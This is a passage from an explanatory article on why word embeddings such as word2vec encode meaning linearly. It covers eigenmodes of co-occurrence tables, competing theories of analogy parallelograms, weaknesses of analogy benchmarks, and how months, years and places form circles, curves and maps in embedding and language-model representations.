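Topics line up with single modes, but more abstract contrasts usually do not. Karkada, Simon and colleagues took around 30 pairs of verb forms, such as "went" and "going", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and asked which modes made up the average difference. A handful of strong modes made up most of it, and no single mode came close to matching it. The words typical of these modes included "appointed" and "established", "announced" and "subsequently", and "early" and "later". Many related to history or change over time, so the model's direction for verb tense is built partly from subjects in which tense matters.

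If tense were a perfectly clean direction, all 30 differences would be the same vector. The eigenvalues of their Gram matrix show how far they are from this. Identical differences would give one large eigenvalue and 29 zeros, while unrelated ones would give a broad spread with no dominant eigenvalue.

The actual eigenvalues form a broad spread plus one outlier, or "spike". The spread fits the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues that random noise produces. Mathematicians call this combination a spiked random matrix. The spike is the signal: in every category of the analogy test, the average difference accounts for more than 90% of it. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

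largest eigenvalue / average of the non-zero eigenvalues.

A ratio of 1 means that no shared direction stands out, and with 30 noisy differences the ratio can approach 30.

Extra dimensions can lower the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average. Suppose, for example, that each of the 30 differences has a squared length of 1, with 0.4 from a part shared by all pairs and 0.6 from a part specific to that pair, at right angles to everything else. The largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 12.6 and the average is 1, so the ratio is 12.6. Now add dimensions that carry no information about tense but add 1 to the squared length of each pair's specific part. The largest eigenvalue rises to 13.6 and the average to 2, so the ratio falls to 6.8. The cosine similarity between any two differences also falls, from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the original coordinates have not changed.

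In the Wikipedia embeddings, the ratio also rises and then falls as the number of dimensions increases, because the early modes include the informative ones and later modes add mostly noise. Categories with a higher peak ratio reach higher analogy accuracy. But accuracy need not fall with the ratio, because an analogy only requires the right word to be closer than the alternatives, and extra dimensions can move the alternatives further away.

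Karkada and colleagues say that models learn signal before noise during training. To measure this, they computed embeddings of different sizes from M* and relied on the rank-by-rank result to treat a smaller model as an earlier stage of a larger one. The noise also resembles random vectors less closely than it first appears. For verb tense, the noise in 128-dimensional embeddings looks like random vectors in about 64 dimensions, and the noise in 1,024-dimensional embeddings looks like random vectors in about 91. The researchers suspect the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others.

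Averaging the differences from many word pairs gives a better estimate of a concept's direction than using a single pair. In the invented example with added noise, the difference for one pair has a cosine of only 0.45 with the shared direction. Averaging all 30 raises it to 0.94, because the pair-specific parts largely cancel. "Kind" minus "cruel" would likewise contain much that is specific to those two words. A fitted probe can also reduce the noise by giving uninformative coordinates small weights, but identifying those coordinates requires enough labelled examples.

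Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, found a similar rise and fall in networks trained on labelled examples. In an example with red and blue squares and circles, they took the difference between square and circle for each colour and compared the two differences using their cosine. The cosine is 1 when shape has the same direction for both colours. One mode represents the part of the difference that both colours share, and another represents the part that reverses with colour. If their strengths are 10 and 2, the cosine is (10 − 2)/(10 + 2) = 0.67.

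In the solvable linear network, the shared mode grows first when the data favour it, so the cosine rises above its eventual value before the second mode pulls it down. With smaller starting weights, the peak is closer to 1 and lasts longer, possibly longer than anyone would train. Smaller starting weights also produced a higher peak in small image-recognition networks, which the mathematics does not cover. Under mild conditions, a shape probe fitted on red examples makes more mistakes on blue ones as the cosine falls, so how well a probe transfers to new material may depend on when training stopped.

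### What the solution assumes

The exact solution requires tied weights, equal weighting of all pairs and a very small start. Standard word2vec has none of these.

With tied weights, the table of dot products cannot have negative eigenvalues, but M* has many. A negative eigenvalue belongs to a contrast in which words on the same side co-occur less than chance predicts. In the Wikipedia table, 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were not negative, so a model with 200 dimensions uses them all long before it has learned every positive mode.

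Separate word and context vectors can represent negative modes too, but then we need to know how training divides each mode's strength between the two sets. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues solve this for a special starting point, where the context vectors are a rotated copy of the word vectors. If W and C are the tables of word and context vectors, WᵀW − CᵀC starts at zero and training in very small steps never changes it, so the two sets share every mode's strength equally. The model then learns modes in order of absolute eigenvalue, and the word vectors represent negative modes as if they were positive. Two words that seldom appear together but appear with the same other words can therefore still end up with similar vectors. For this starting point, the result provides the kind of proof that Levy and Goldberg lacked in 2014.

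Karkada, Simon and colleagues regard the assumption of equal weighting as their main limitation. Word2vec also reduces the influence of common words, by dropping some of their occurrences and by adjusting how it draws random words, but not by the same formula. The adjustment to random draws treats the two words in a pair differently, which the theorem does not allow. The evidence supporting the assumption is that the real program, with all its own adjustments, learned nearly the same modes in practice.

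However, the order can depend heavily on the choice of weights. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified next-word prediction model trained with a square loss. With a suitable weighting, the model learned all its modes at the same time. Whether strong modes are learned first therefore depends on the loss and the weighting, and has to be checked again for each new training procedure.

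The small start appears to be the least worrying of the three. Word2vec's usual starting vectors give each mode an initial s of about 0.1, and Karkada, Simon and colleagues also tried 10⁻¹². The modes grew similarly in both cases, even though the experiments used random batches of text and finite steps. This is probably because the starting size enters the formula only through a logarithm. For eigenvalues of 10 and 2, a start of s = 0.1 gives learning times of 0.7 and 2.6 instead of 1.2 and 5.0, so training learns both modes sooner but still at well-separated times.

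These checks cover one corpus and a modest vocabulary, and they do not include GloVe. Even so, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* later built on the result, studying what shape the eigenvectors of M* take when the co-occurrence table has a particular structure.

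## Why differences in meaning become parallel vectors

The vector from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen", and the four words form a parallelogram. This is why the word nearest to king − man + woman, excluding those three words, is usually "queen". Word2vec trains only on pairs of words, and its loss contains no term that rewards parallelograms.

Every explanation so far translates the parallelogram into a condition on word counts. The conditions differ between explanations, and some do not hold in real text.

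### Ratios of probabilities

Pennington, Socher and Manning designed GloVe around the idea that differences in meaning correspond to ratios of probabilities. Let p(c|king) be the probability that a word near "king" is c. In an invented example, "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" is much more common near "king" than near "man", but it is about equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally rare near "man" and "woman". For both words,

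p(c|king) / p(c|queen) ≈ p(c|man) / p(c|woman),

and the proposal is that this holds for every word c when the four words form an analogy.

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences. The frequency of c itself cancels, which leaves

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) ≈ PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c).

The four rows of the PMI table therefore form a parallelogram. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst proved that the word2vec vectors also form one if their dot products reproduce the table exactly and the context vectors span the whole space. Real embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly. We would also still need to explain why replacing "queen" with "king" raises the chance of finding "he" nearby by the same factor as replacing "woman" with "man".

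### A random walk through topics

In *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), Sanjeev Arora and colleagues tried to explain this with a model of how text is generated. A "discourse vector" represents what the text is about and drifts slowly in a random walk. At each step, the probability that the next word is w is proportional to exp(discourse vector · v(w)), where v(w) is the vector for w. Neighbouring words come from nearly the same discourse vector, so words whose vectors point in similar directions often co-occur.

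Arora and colleagues derived a formula by assuming that word vectors are spread uniformly over all directions. PMI(i,j) is then approximately proportional to v(i) · v(j), and moderate violations of the ratio condition distort the parallelogram only slightly.

If this assumption held, the vectors would spread equally in d dimensions and have d principal components of equal strength, so the PMI table should have d nearly equal eigenvalues. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) computed the eigenvalues for Wikipedia in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* and found that they vary widely, with no cluster of nearly equal values. A perfectly symmetric space would also have no special directions, but the top eigenvectors of real tables line up with recognisable differences in meaning.

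### Paraphrases

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, dropped the assumption about directions and worked with paraphrases instead. They defined "king" as a paraphrase of the set {man, royal} if the same words appear around "king" as around "man" and "royal" together. They proved that in the original skip-gram model, the paraphrase's vector is the sum of the vectors of the words in the set if all words in the vocabulary are equally frequent.

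Analogies then follow by subtraction. Suppose that "man" paraphrases {woman, R} and "king" paraphrases {queen, R}, where R is whatever makes the difference in both cases. Then

v(man) = v(woman) + r and v(king) = v(queen) + r,

so v(queen) = v(king) − v(man) + v(woman). Since r cancels, R does not have to consist of actual words.

However, word frequencies in real text are extremely unequal. Gittens and colleagues proved that, without the assumption of equal frequency, combining words requires solving a system of nonlinear equations, and simple addition no longer follows.

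Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, removed the need for equal frequencies by comparing two sets of words, {king, woman} and {man, queen}. For every neighbour c,

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error is

log [ p(c | man, queen) / p(c | king, woman) ],

where p(c | man, queen) is the probability of c in places where both "man" and "queen" are nearby. If "palace" has a probability of 2.2% near "man" and "queen" and 2% near "king" and "woman", the error is log 1.1, or about 0.10. The dependence error reflects how strongly the two words in each set attract each other, both in general and in the presence of c. It vanishes if "king" and "woman" attract each other exactly as much as "man" and "queen" do.

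This equation holds for any four words, even "king", "man", "woman" and "teapot", because the error terms absorb any difference. It therefore explains real analogies only if their errors are small.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) measured these errors on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the required word sets, such as {king, woman}, appeared together within the five-word window, so the errors were undefined for most analogies. Yet word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, solved analogies about as well as usual.

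Where the errors were defined, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million candidate word pairs by how well they paraphrased the first set. The correct pair's average rank was in the millions for nearly every kind of relation. That is often in the top tenth, so the paraphrase relation is not pure chance, but it is too imprecise for an analogy test, which has to pick one word out of the whole vocabulary. The dependence errors did not cancel either, and were three to nine times as large as the paraphrase errors.

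Allen and Hospedales assumed a corpus and window large enough for all the relevant word combinations to occur. Their equation may describe that ideal case well, but word2vec cannot have learned its parallelograms from combinations missing from its training text.

### Sides of equal length

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst also proposed a condition of their own, based on the lengths of the parallelogram's sides. For two word vectors x and y,

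‖x − y‖² = x·x + y·y − 2x·y.

Suppose that the dot products match PMI exactly, that the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors, and that every word co-occurs with itself in fixed proportion to its frequency. Substituting PMI for each dot product then gives, up to a scale factor,

‖x − y‖² = constant − [PMI(x,y) + log P(x,y)].

The quantity in brackets is the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal length, so "king" and "queen" must have the same csPMI as "man" and "woman", and "king" and "man" must have the same csPMI as "queen" and "woman".

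In their experiments, analogies worked better in categories where csPMI varied less between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and variance. Word2vec solved 95.4% of the questions about well-known capitals but only 9.2% of those about currencies. But the typical capital co-occurred with its country 3,436 times, and the typical currency only 19 times. Rare pairs have both noisy counts and poorly fitted vectors, which could produce much of the correlation even if the theorem didn't apply.

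The geometry also requires the four words to lie in one plane. If we fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, opposite sides keep their lengths but stop being parallel. Allen and Hospedales raised this objection, and a revised version of *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* states the condition explicitly. Fournier and Dunbar think real embeddings are unlikely to meet it, since their sides are only weakly parallel. The scaled copies are also a problem because, like tied weights, they would rule out the negative eigenvalues that real PMI tables have.

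### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues begin with an idea from psychology, that people characterise a word by a list of features. In their model, each word is a list of d attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not and feminine or not, coded as +1 and −1. Every combination of values is a word, so there are 2^d words. Each attribute influences co-occurrence independently of the others, which means that its effects multiply:

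P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d.

If both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the two words agree on it and 1 − s when they differ, where the strength s is between 0 and 1.

For "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender 0.3. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times as often as chance predicts. The full table is:

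| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.08 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| woman | 1.12 | 2.08 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| king | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| queen | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 2.08 |

The top left quarter is the small gender table (1.3 for agreement, 0.7 for difference) multiplied by 1.6, and the top right quarter is the same table multiplied by 0.4. Mathematicians call a table built this way a Kronecker product. Its eigenvectors are products of the small tables' eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues.

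Each small table has a uniform eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 and a contrast with eigenvalue 2s, which is 1.2 for royalty and 0.6 for gender. The large table therefore has four eigenmodes:

- uniform, with eigenvalue 2 × 2 = 4
- royalty, with eigenvalue 1.2 × 2 = 2.4
- gender, with eigenvalue 2 × 0.6 = 1.2
- royalty times gender, with eigenvalue 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The last mode separates "man" and "queen" from "woman" and "king", which breaks the parallelogram. If we build embeddings from all four modes, king − man + woman is 1.70 from "queen" but only 1.39 from "king", so the arithmetic returns "king" instead of "queen".

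Dropping the weakest mode fixes this example but doesn't work in general. If three attributes have strengths 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the product of the first two has strength 0.30, which makes it stronger than the third attribute. An embedding would therefore include this unwanted mode before it included all the attributes.

### Why the logarithm helps

The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. For royalty, log f is log 1.6 = 0.47 when two words agree and log 0.4 = −0.92 when they differ, which we can write as −0.22 ± 0.69. For gender, it is −0.05 ± 0.31. Let r and g be +1 or −1 for royalty and gender. The sign is positive exactly when the two words' values multiply to +1, so

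PMI(i,j) = −0.27 + 0.69 r(i)r(j) + 0.31 g(i)g(j).

In general, the coefficient for an attribute of strength s is ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s)).

The constant −0.27 belongs to the uniform mode, which does not affect differences between words. The rest is a dot product of two-dimensional vectors whose coordinates are ±√0.69 = ±0.83 for royalty and ±√0.31 = ±0.56 for gender:

| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
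| man | −0.83 | −0.56 |
| woman | −0.83 | +0.56 |
| king | +0.83 | −0.56 |
| queen | +0.83 | +0.56 |

Now king − man + woman = (0.83, 0.56), which is exactly "queen". The mode for royalty times gender has disappeared.

The embeddings are now affine in the attributes: each word's vector is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute. Switching gender therefore adds the same vector whatever the word's other attributes are. With eight attributes, and so 256 words, the table of raw ratios can have 256 modes, but the PMI table has at most nine. This remains true if the strengths differ widely or one value of an attribute is rarer than the other. Word2vec-like models learn M* instead of PMI, but this makes little difference in the four-word example, where the unwanted coordinate is ±0.15 for M*, compared with ±0.42 for the raw ratios.

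Independence is the most important assumption. If gender changed which words appear near royal words more than it did for other words, the product mode would remain after taking the logarithm. Independence also guarantees Pennington and colleagues' ratio condition, because every factor except gender's cancels in both ratios. Since the model assumes independence, it doesn't prove that real text satisfies the condition, but it gives a plausible reason for it. It also makes predictions about embeddings of different sizes and about damaged data, which the condition alone does not.

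### Noise, missing words and missing pairs

Korchinski and colleagues tested the model's predictions on Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and the 19,544 analogy questions that Mikolov and colleagues compiled. They added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm, so word pairs that never co-occur got −4.6 instead of minus infinity. The log table was more accurate than the raw ratios, and its accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. In the noiseless model, the log table reaches 100% accuracy once the embedding has as many dimensions as there are attributes, while the raw ratios lose accuracy as product modes mix with the attributes.

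Real counts are noisy, so the model was also tested with an independent random number added to every cell of its log table. The attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, but the largest noise eigenvalue grows only with the square root of that number. With 256 words and noise of standard deviation 1, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 32, while attributes of strength 0.6 and 0.3 have eigenvalues of about 177 and 79. With 4,096 words, the largest noise eigenvalue is 128, and the attribute eigenvalues are 2,839 and 1,268. Accuracy stayed high until the embeddings had enough dimensions to include many noise modes.

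Real languages also don't have a word for every combination of attributes. In a model with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the table's cells, and added mild noise. Analogies still worked very well with 12 or more dimensions. Random deletion is an easy test, though, because it leaves the attributes almost uncorrelated. Real vocabularies have systematic gaps, and attributes that usually occur together would be harder to separate.

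The most surprising robustness result came from an experiment on real text. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, asked whether word2vec needs to see "king" near "queen" at all. For each relation, they deleted every sentence containing one of its pairs from a large web corpus. They replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one word of the pair, so that the words stayed about equally frequent. In a harsher version, they did the same for sentences containing any two words from the relation's whole vocabulary, including combinations such as "king" and "woman". They then retrained word2vec and measured its accuracy on analogies:

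| Relation | Full corpus | Pairs never together | No two relation words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1% | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Nationality (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Well-known capitals | 61.7% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| All capitals | 49.4% | 32.7% | 33.6% |
| US cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Average | 51.9% | 43.9% | 42.7% |

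Some of the ability is lost, especially for capitals, but most of it remains. In the attribute model, this is because a word has only one direct partner per attribute, while its relations with all the other words carry the same information. For example, "king" still appears near "he" and "queen" near "she". Blanking out all direct pairs in the model changes the eigenvalues by an amount at most proportional to the square root of the number of words, as noise does. Korchinski and colleagues also blanked out the matching pairs in the Wikipedia table and found little loss of accuracy.

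This result counts against the accounts based on csPMI and paraphrases. With the direct pairs removed, the csPMI of "king" and "queen" is minus infinity. In the harsher version, "king" and "woman" never appear in the same sentence, so there are no neighbouring words to examine. A low-dimensional embedding could fill in the missing values, but the explanation would then depend on the rest of the table, as in the attribute model.

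The model is still a large simplification, partly because most words have no value for some attributes. Adding a third, neutral value creates an extra mode but keeps the contrast between the two opposite values. Korchinski and colleagues leave two other complications for later work: words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in hierarchies.

### What analogy scores measure

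Much of the evidence for parallelograms comes from an analogy test that is easier than it looks, because it excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without this exclusion. In 93% of cases, the word nearest to the result was the input word in the position of "king" in king − man + woman, and in another 5% it was the one in the position of "woman".

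Excluding the input words leaves a second shortcut. If "bananas" is the nearest neighbour of "banana", then almost any small step from "banana" gives the right plural. Linzen solved 70% of the plural questions by returning the nearest neighbour and ignoring the other pair. Moving in the opposite direction still solved 45%. Across all the questions, the nearest neighbour alone scored 24%, compared with 60% for the full arithmetic.

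Accuracy also depends on the direction of the analogy. Going from a US city to its state worked 69% of the time, but going from a state to a city worked only 17%, although both use the same vector difference, reversed. Many cities share a state, so these differences cannot all be the same. *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) also found that success depends on how similar the words already are, and argued against using vector differences either as a benchmark or as a model of how embeddings represent relations.

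Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the flaws of the test from the question of whether the differences are parallel. They used 40 relations with 50 word pairs each and measured the cosine between differences directly. As a control, they shuffled the pairs, so that "France" might go with "Beijing" and "China" with "Paris". If countries occupy one region and capitals another, even shuffled differences will be somewhat parallel. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true differences are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 is chance. These are the results for word2vec:

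| Kind of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb forms) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (prefixes, suffixes) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations (synonyms, opposites) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Parallel differences are therefore real despite the criticism, but they are weak. They are clear for grammar but only slightly above chance for world knowledge, where most of the parallelism comes from countries and capitals forming separate clusters.

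The cosines also explain why the test has to exclude its input words. Suppose that woman − man and queen − king both have length 1, and that the cosine between them is 0.295. Adding woman − man to "king" gives a point at distance 1 from "king". The squared distance from that point to "queen" is 2 − 2 × 0.295 = 1.41, so "queen" is 1.19 away and "king" is closer. "Queen" would be closer only if the cosine exceeded 0.5. Linzen's 93% is therefore compatible with a real shared direction, as long as each pair also has differences that the other pairs don't share.

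The score for dictionary relations also needs caution, because this group includes opposites such as "slow" and "fast" or "aware" and "unaware". These pairs differ in unrelated attributes, so there is no reason under the attribute model to expect their differences to be parallel. The difference between "kind" and "cruel" might still point in the same direction as the difference between "honest" and "dishonest", if being good or bad has the same effect on which words appear near each of them. Testing this would require collecting pairs that differ in that attribute and comparing them with shuffled pairs.

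## Why months form a circle and cities form a map

Two-valued attributes explain parallelograms, but they do not suit the time of year, which changes gradually and repeats. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues therefore give each word a position, such as a date or a point on a map. They assume that the ratio P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)) depends only on the distance between the positions of i and j.

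This property is called translation symmetry, because shifting every word by the same amount leaves the associations unchanged. For example, March and May should be as closely associated as September and November. Each entry of M*, the table whose top eigenmodes word2vec-like models learn, is a function of that ratio, so M* has the same symmetry.

### Four seasons

Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its two neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

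| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by (1, 0, −1, 0), the contrast between winter and summer, gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so the contrast is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The contrast between spring and autumn, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue. The uniform pattern has eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

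Centring the embeddings removes the uniform pattern. Scaling the other three eigenvectors as before gives the seasons' coordinates:

| | Axis 1 (0.9) | Axis 2 (0.9) | Axis 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | +0.67 | 0 | +0.27 |
| spring | 0 | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| summer | −0.67 | 0 | +0.27 |
| autumn | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

The seasons lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.67 in the plane of the first two axes. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, we could rotate these axes by any angle within the plane and they would describe the table equally well, so no single direction in the plane is meaningful on its own.

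The third axis raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The twelve months bend in the same way, and Karkada and colleagues call the resulting shapes "Calendar Pringles".

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

The two contrasts that draw the circle are a cosine and a sine wave with one cycle per year, sampled at four points. The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a closed loop. Take the pattern cos(kx), where x is a word's position, and let C(a) be the association between words at distance a. The word at x has one neighbour at distance a on each side, and together they contribute

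C(a) cos(k(x + a)) + C(a) cos(k(x − a)) = 2C(a) cos(ka) × cos(kx).

This is the original wave multiplied by a number that does not depend on x. Adding up the contributions from all distances therefore only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same holds for sine waves, so the eigenvectors come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. The exceptions are the uniform pattern and, when the number of words is even, the alternating pattern.

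The argument works for any C, but C decides which waves are strongest. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the interval between them. For many evenly spaced words, the eigenvalue of a wave with n cycles is then proportional to

1 / (1 + (2πnℓ)²),

where ℓ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), as a fraction of the whole loop. Slow waves are therefore always stronger than fast ones. If the association falls by that factor every two months, ℓ is 1/6, and the waves with two and three cycles per year are 62% and 44% as tall as the wave with one. The slowest pair draws the circle, and the faster waves, or higher harmonics, add ripples in further dimensions.

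To see these curves in more detail, Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, which gave them 365 points instead of 12. The dates followed the predicted curves.

### Sequences with ends, and maps

Years, unlike months, do not form a loop, so a year near the start of the sequence has neighbours mostly on one side, and the pairing argument fails there. Karkada and colleagues solved this case separately, assuming that the association between two years fades exponentially with the time between them. The principal components are still sine and cosine waves, with the cosines shifted to average zero, but they no longer come in equal pairs or complete a whole number of cycles.

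If the association falls by a factor of e over half the period, the paper's formulas give the first three components 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the period. The first mostly runs from early to late, and the second separates the middle of the period from both ends. Together they form an open arch, which the third component twists out of the plane.

On a map, each word has two coordinates, and the waves can run in any direction. The exact result holds only if the places lie on a regular grid that wraps around at the edges. US states are irregularly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues built a table in which the association between two states fades exponentially with the distance between their centres, then computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, like the strongest waves on a regular grid.

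### How a probe reads a year or a latitude

A linear probe can recover a position because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. If x runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − …].

The first sine wave alone leaves 39% of the variance in x unexplained. The first two leave 24%, the first five 11% and the first ten 6%. Each sine wave has a cosine partner that does not help the probe, so reaching these figures takes 2, 4, 10 and 20 principal components.

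Karkada and colleagues prove that when slow waves are the strongest, the best probe's squared error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the number of coordinates. For a timeline (D = 1), doubling the number of components halves this bound. For a map (D = 2), halving it takes four times as many components, because many more waves of each length fit in two dimensions.

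The proof assumes that positions wrap around, which is not true of years. Karkada and colleagues still tested its prediction on Wikipedia embeddings of the years from 1900 onwards, and the error on the years used to fit the probe fell at about the predicted rate. The error on other years rose sharply when the number of components reached the number of training years, because the probe could then fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Penalizing large weights removed this peak.

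These results help explain what Gurnee and Tegmark had found in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fitted probes to only the largest principal components of Llama-2's hidden states, and found that predicting roughly the right order took far fewer components than predicting accurate values. One would expect this if a few slow waves give a rough ordering and faster waves correct the distances. However, they also found that several of the top components separated kinds of entity, which a theory of position alone does not predict.

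They also raised the objection that a model might store only which country a place is in, and the probe could then assign each country its average latitude and longitude. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing scores 0.5. For the largest Llama-2 model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but at the wrong coordinates. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 against 0.119).

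This is some evidence for a continuous map, though a hierarchy of regions larger than countries could produce the same result. Barenholtz found that both the language models and the fixed word vectors ordered items poorly within a country or century. Poor ordering within countries is compatible with a list of countries, but also with the wave theory's blurred map, because distinguishing nearby places requires the fastest and weakest waves.

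Barenholtz also tested fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name. These vectors matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death, so richer word associations account for much of the language models' advantage.

Finding a timeline doesn't require fitting a probe. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a whole text into one vector. They subtracted the embeddings of early texts from those of late ones and ranked other texts along the resulting direction. This recovered a meaningful chronological order for US presidents' State of the Union addresses. The theory suggests this can work because the cosine waves have the same value at both ends of a timeline, so they cancel in the subtraction,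 while the sine waves that distinguish early from late remain.

### Comparison with real models

Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on three kinds of model. They built word embeddings for the 25,000 most common words, using 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia text. They also used EmbeddingGemma, a text embedding model with 308 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, they put each word at the end of a short prompt, such as "The month of the year is January", and took the hidden state at the last token.

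| Concept | Prediction | Word embeddings | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Closed loop | Matches, with "May" left out when finding the axes | Matches |
| Years 1700–2020 | Open, rippled curve | Matches, with kinks at the world wars | Matches, with extra similarity between years that share final digits |
| 48 US states | Slow variation across the map | Broadly matches | Broadly matches after removing the first component |

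EmbeddingGemma, which they tested only on the states, also broadly matched.

Most of the exceptions have identifiable causes. "May" is also a verb, which distorts its fixed vector. Wikipedia has an unusually large number of articles about the two world wars, so those years break the symmetry. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, which makes 1735, 1835 and 1935 look alike. Its first component for the states separates two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

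For months and years, Karkada and colleagues estimated from the corpus how quickly the association fades, without looking at the embeddings. The match in the waves' shapes and relative sizes is therefore a real test of the theory. The theory usually gets the waves' overall size wrong, because the simple version ignores M*'s negative eigenvalues. The evidence for the states is weaker, because the researchers chose the rate of fading by eye and compared the maps visually. However, they report that the patterns barely depend on the rate chosen.

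### A circle without any month pairs

Months form a circle even without data on how often they appear near each other, so the circle doesn't come only from those co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M* that pairs two months to zero, the value for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the removed associations.

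As with "king" and "queen", the information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". The embedding has 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the edited table and does not reproduce the zeros. The time of year is one of those patterns because it affects so much of the vocabulary.

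The names of the four seasons can still form a circle after the 16 matrix entries that pair two season names are set to zero, as long as each season has extra words that follow the same pattern of associations. In a three-dimensional embedding, which keeps the uniform pattern and the circle, the season names lie on a circle of radius 0.67 before the deletion. Afterwards, the radius is 0.45 with one extra word per season, 0.62 with ten and 0.66 with a hundred.

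The circle's eigenvalue grows with the vocabulary, as the attributes' eigenvalues did, but the deleted block stays the same size. Before the deletion, the circle's eigenvalue is 0.9(n + 1), and the gap to the nearest different eigenvalue is 0.6(n + 1). The deletion cannot shift any eigenvalue by more than 1.9, the largest eigenvalue of the deleted block. With a hundred extra words per season, the gap is about 61. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the deletion can tilt the plane of the circle by at most something on the order of 1.9/61, or a few per cent. Karkada and colleagues use the same argument for the 144 month pairs, which are a fixed number of entries in a table with many seasonal words.

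Their model also explains the symmetry. Suppose each seasonal word is most common at its own time of year, and all these words' frequencies rise and fall around their peaks in the same way. If the peaks are spread evenly over the year, the association between two words depends only on the time between their peaks. The circle remains when two-valued attributes also influence co-occurrence independently, because taking the logarithm turns the combined influence into a sum, as it did for royalty and gender.

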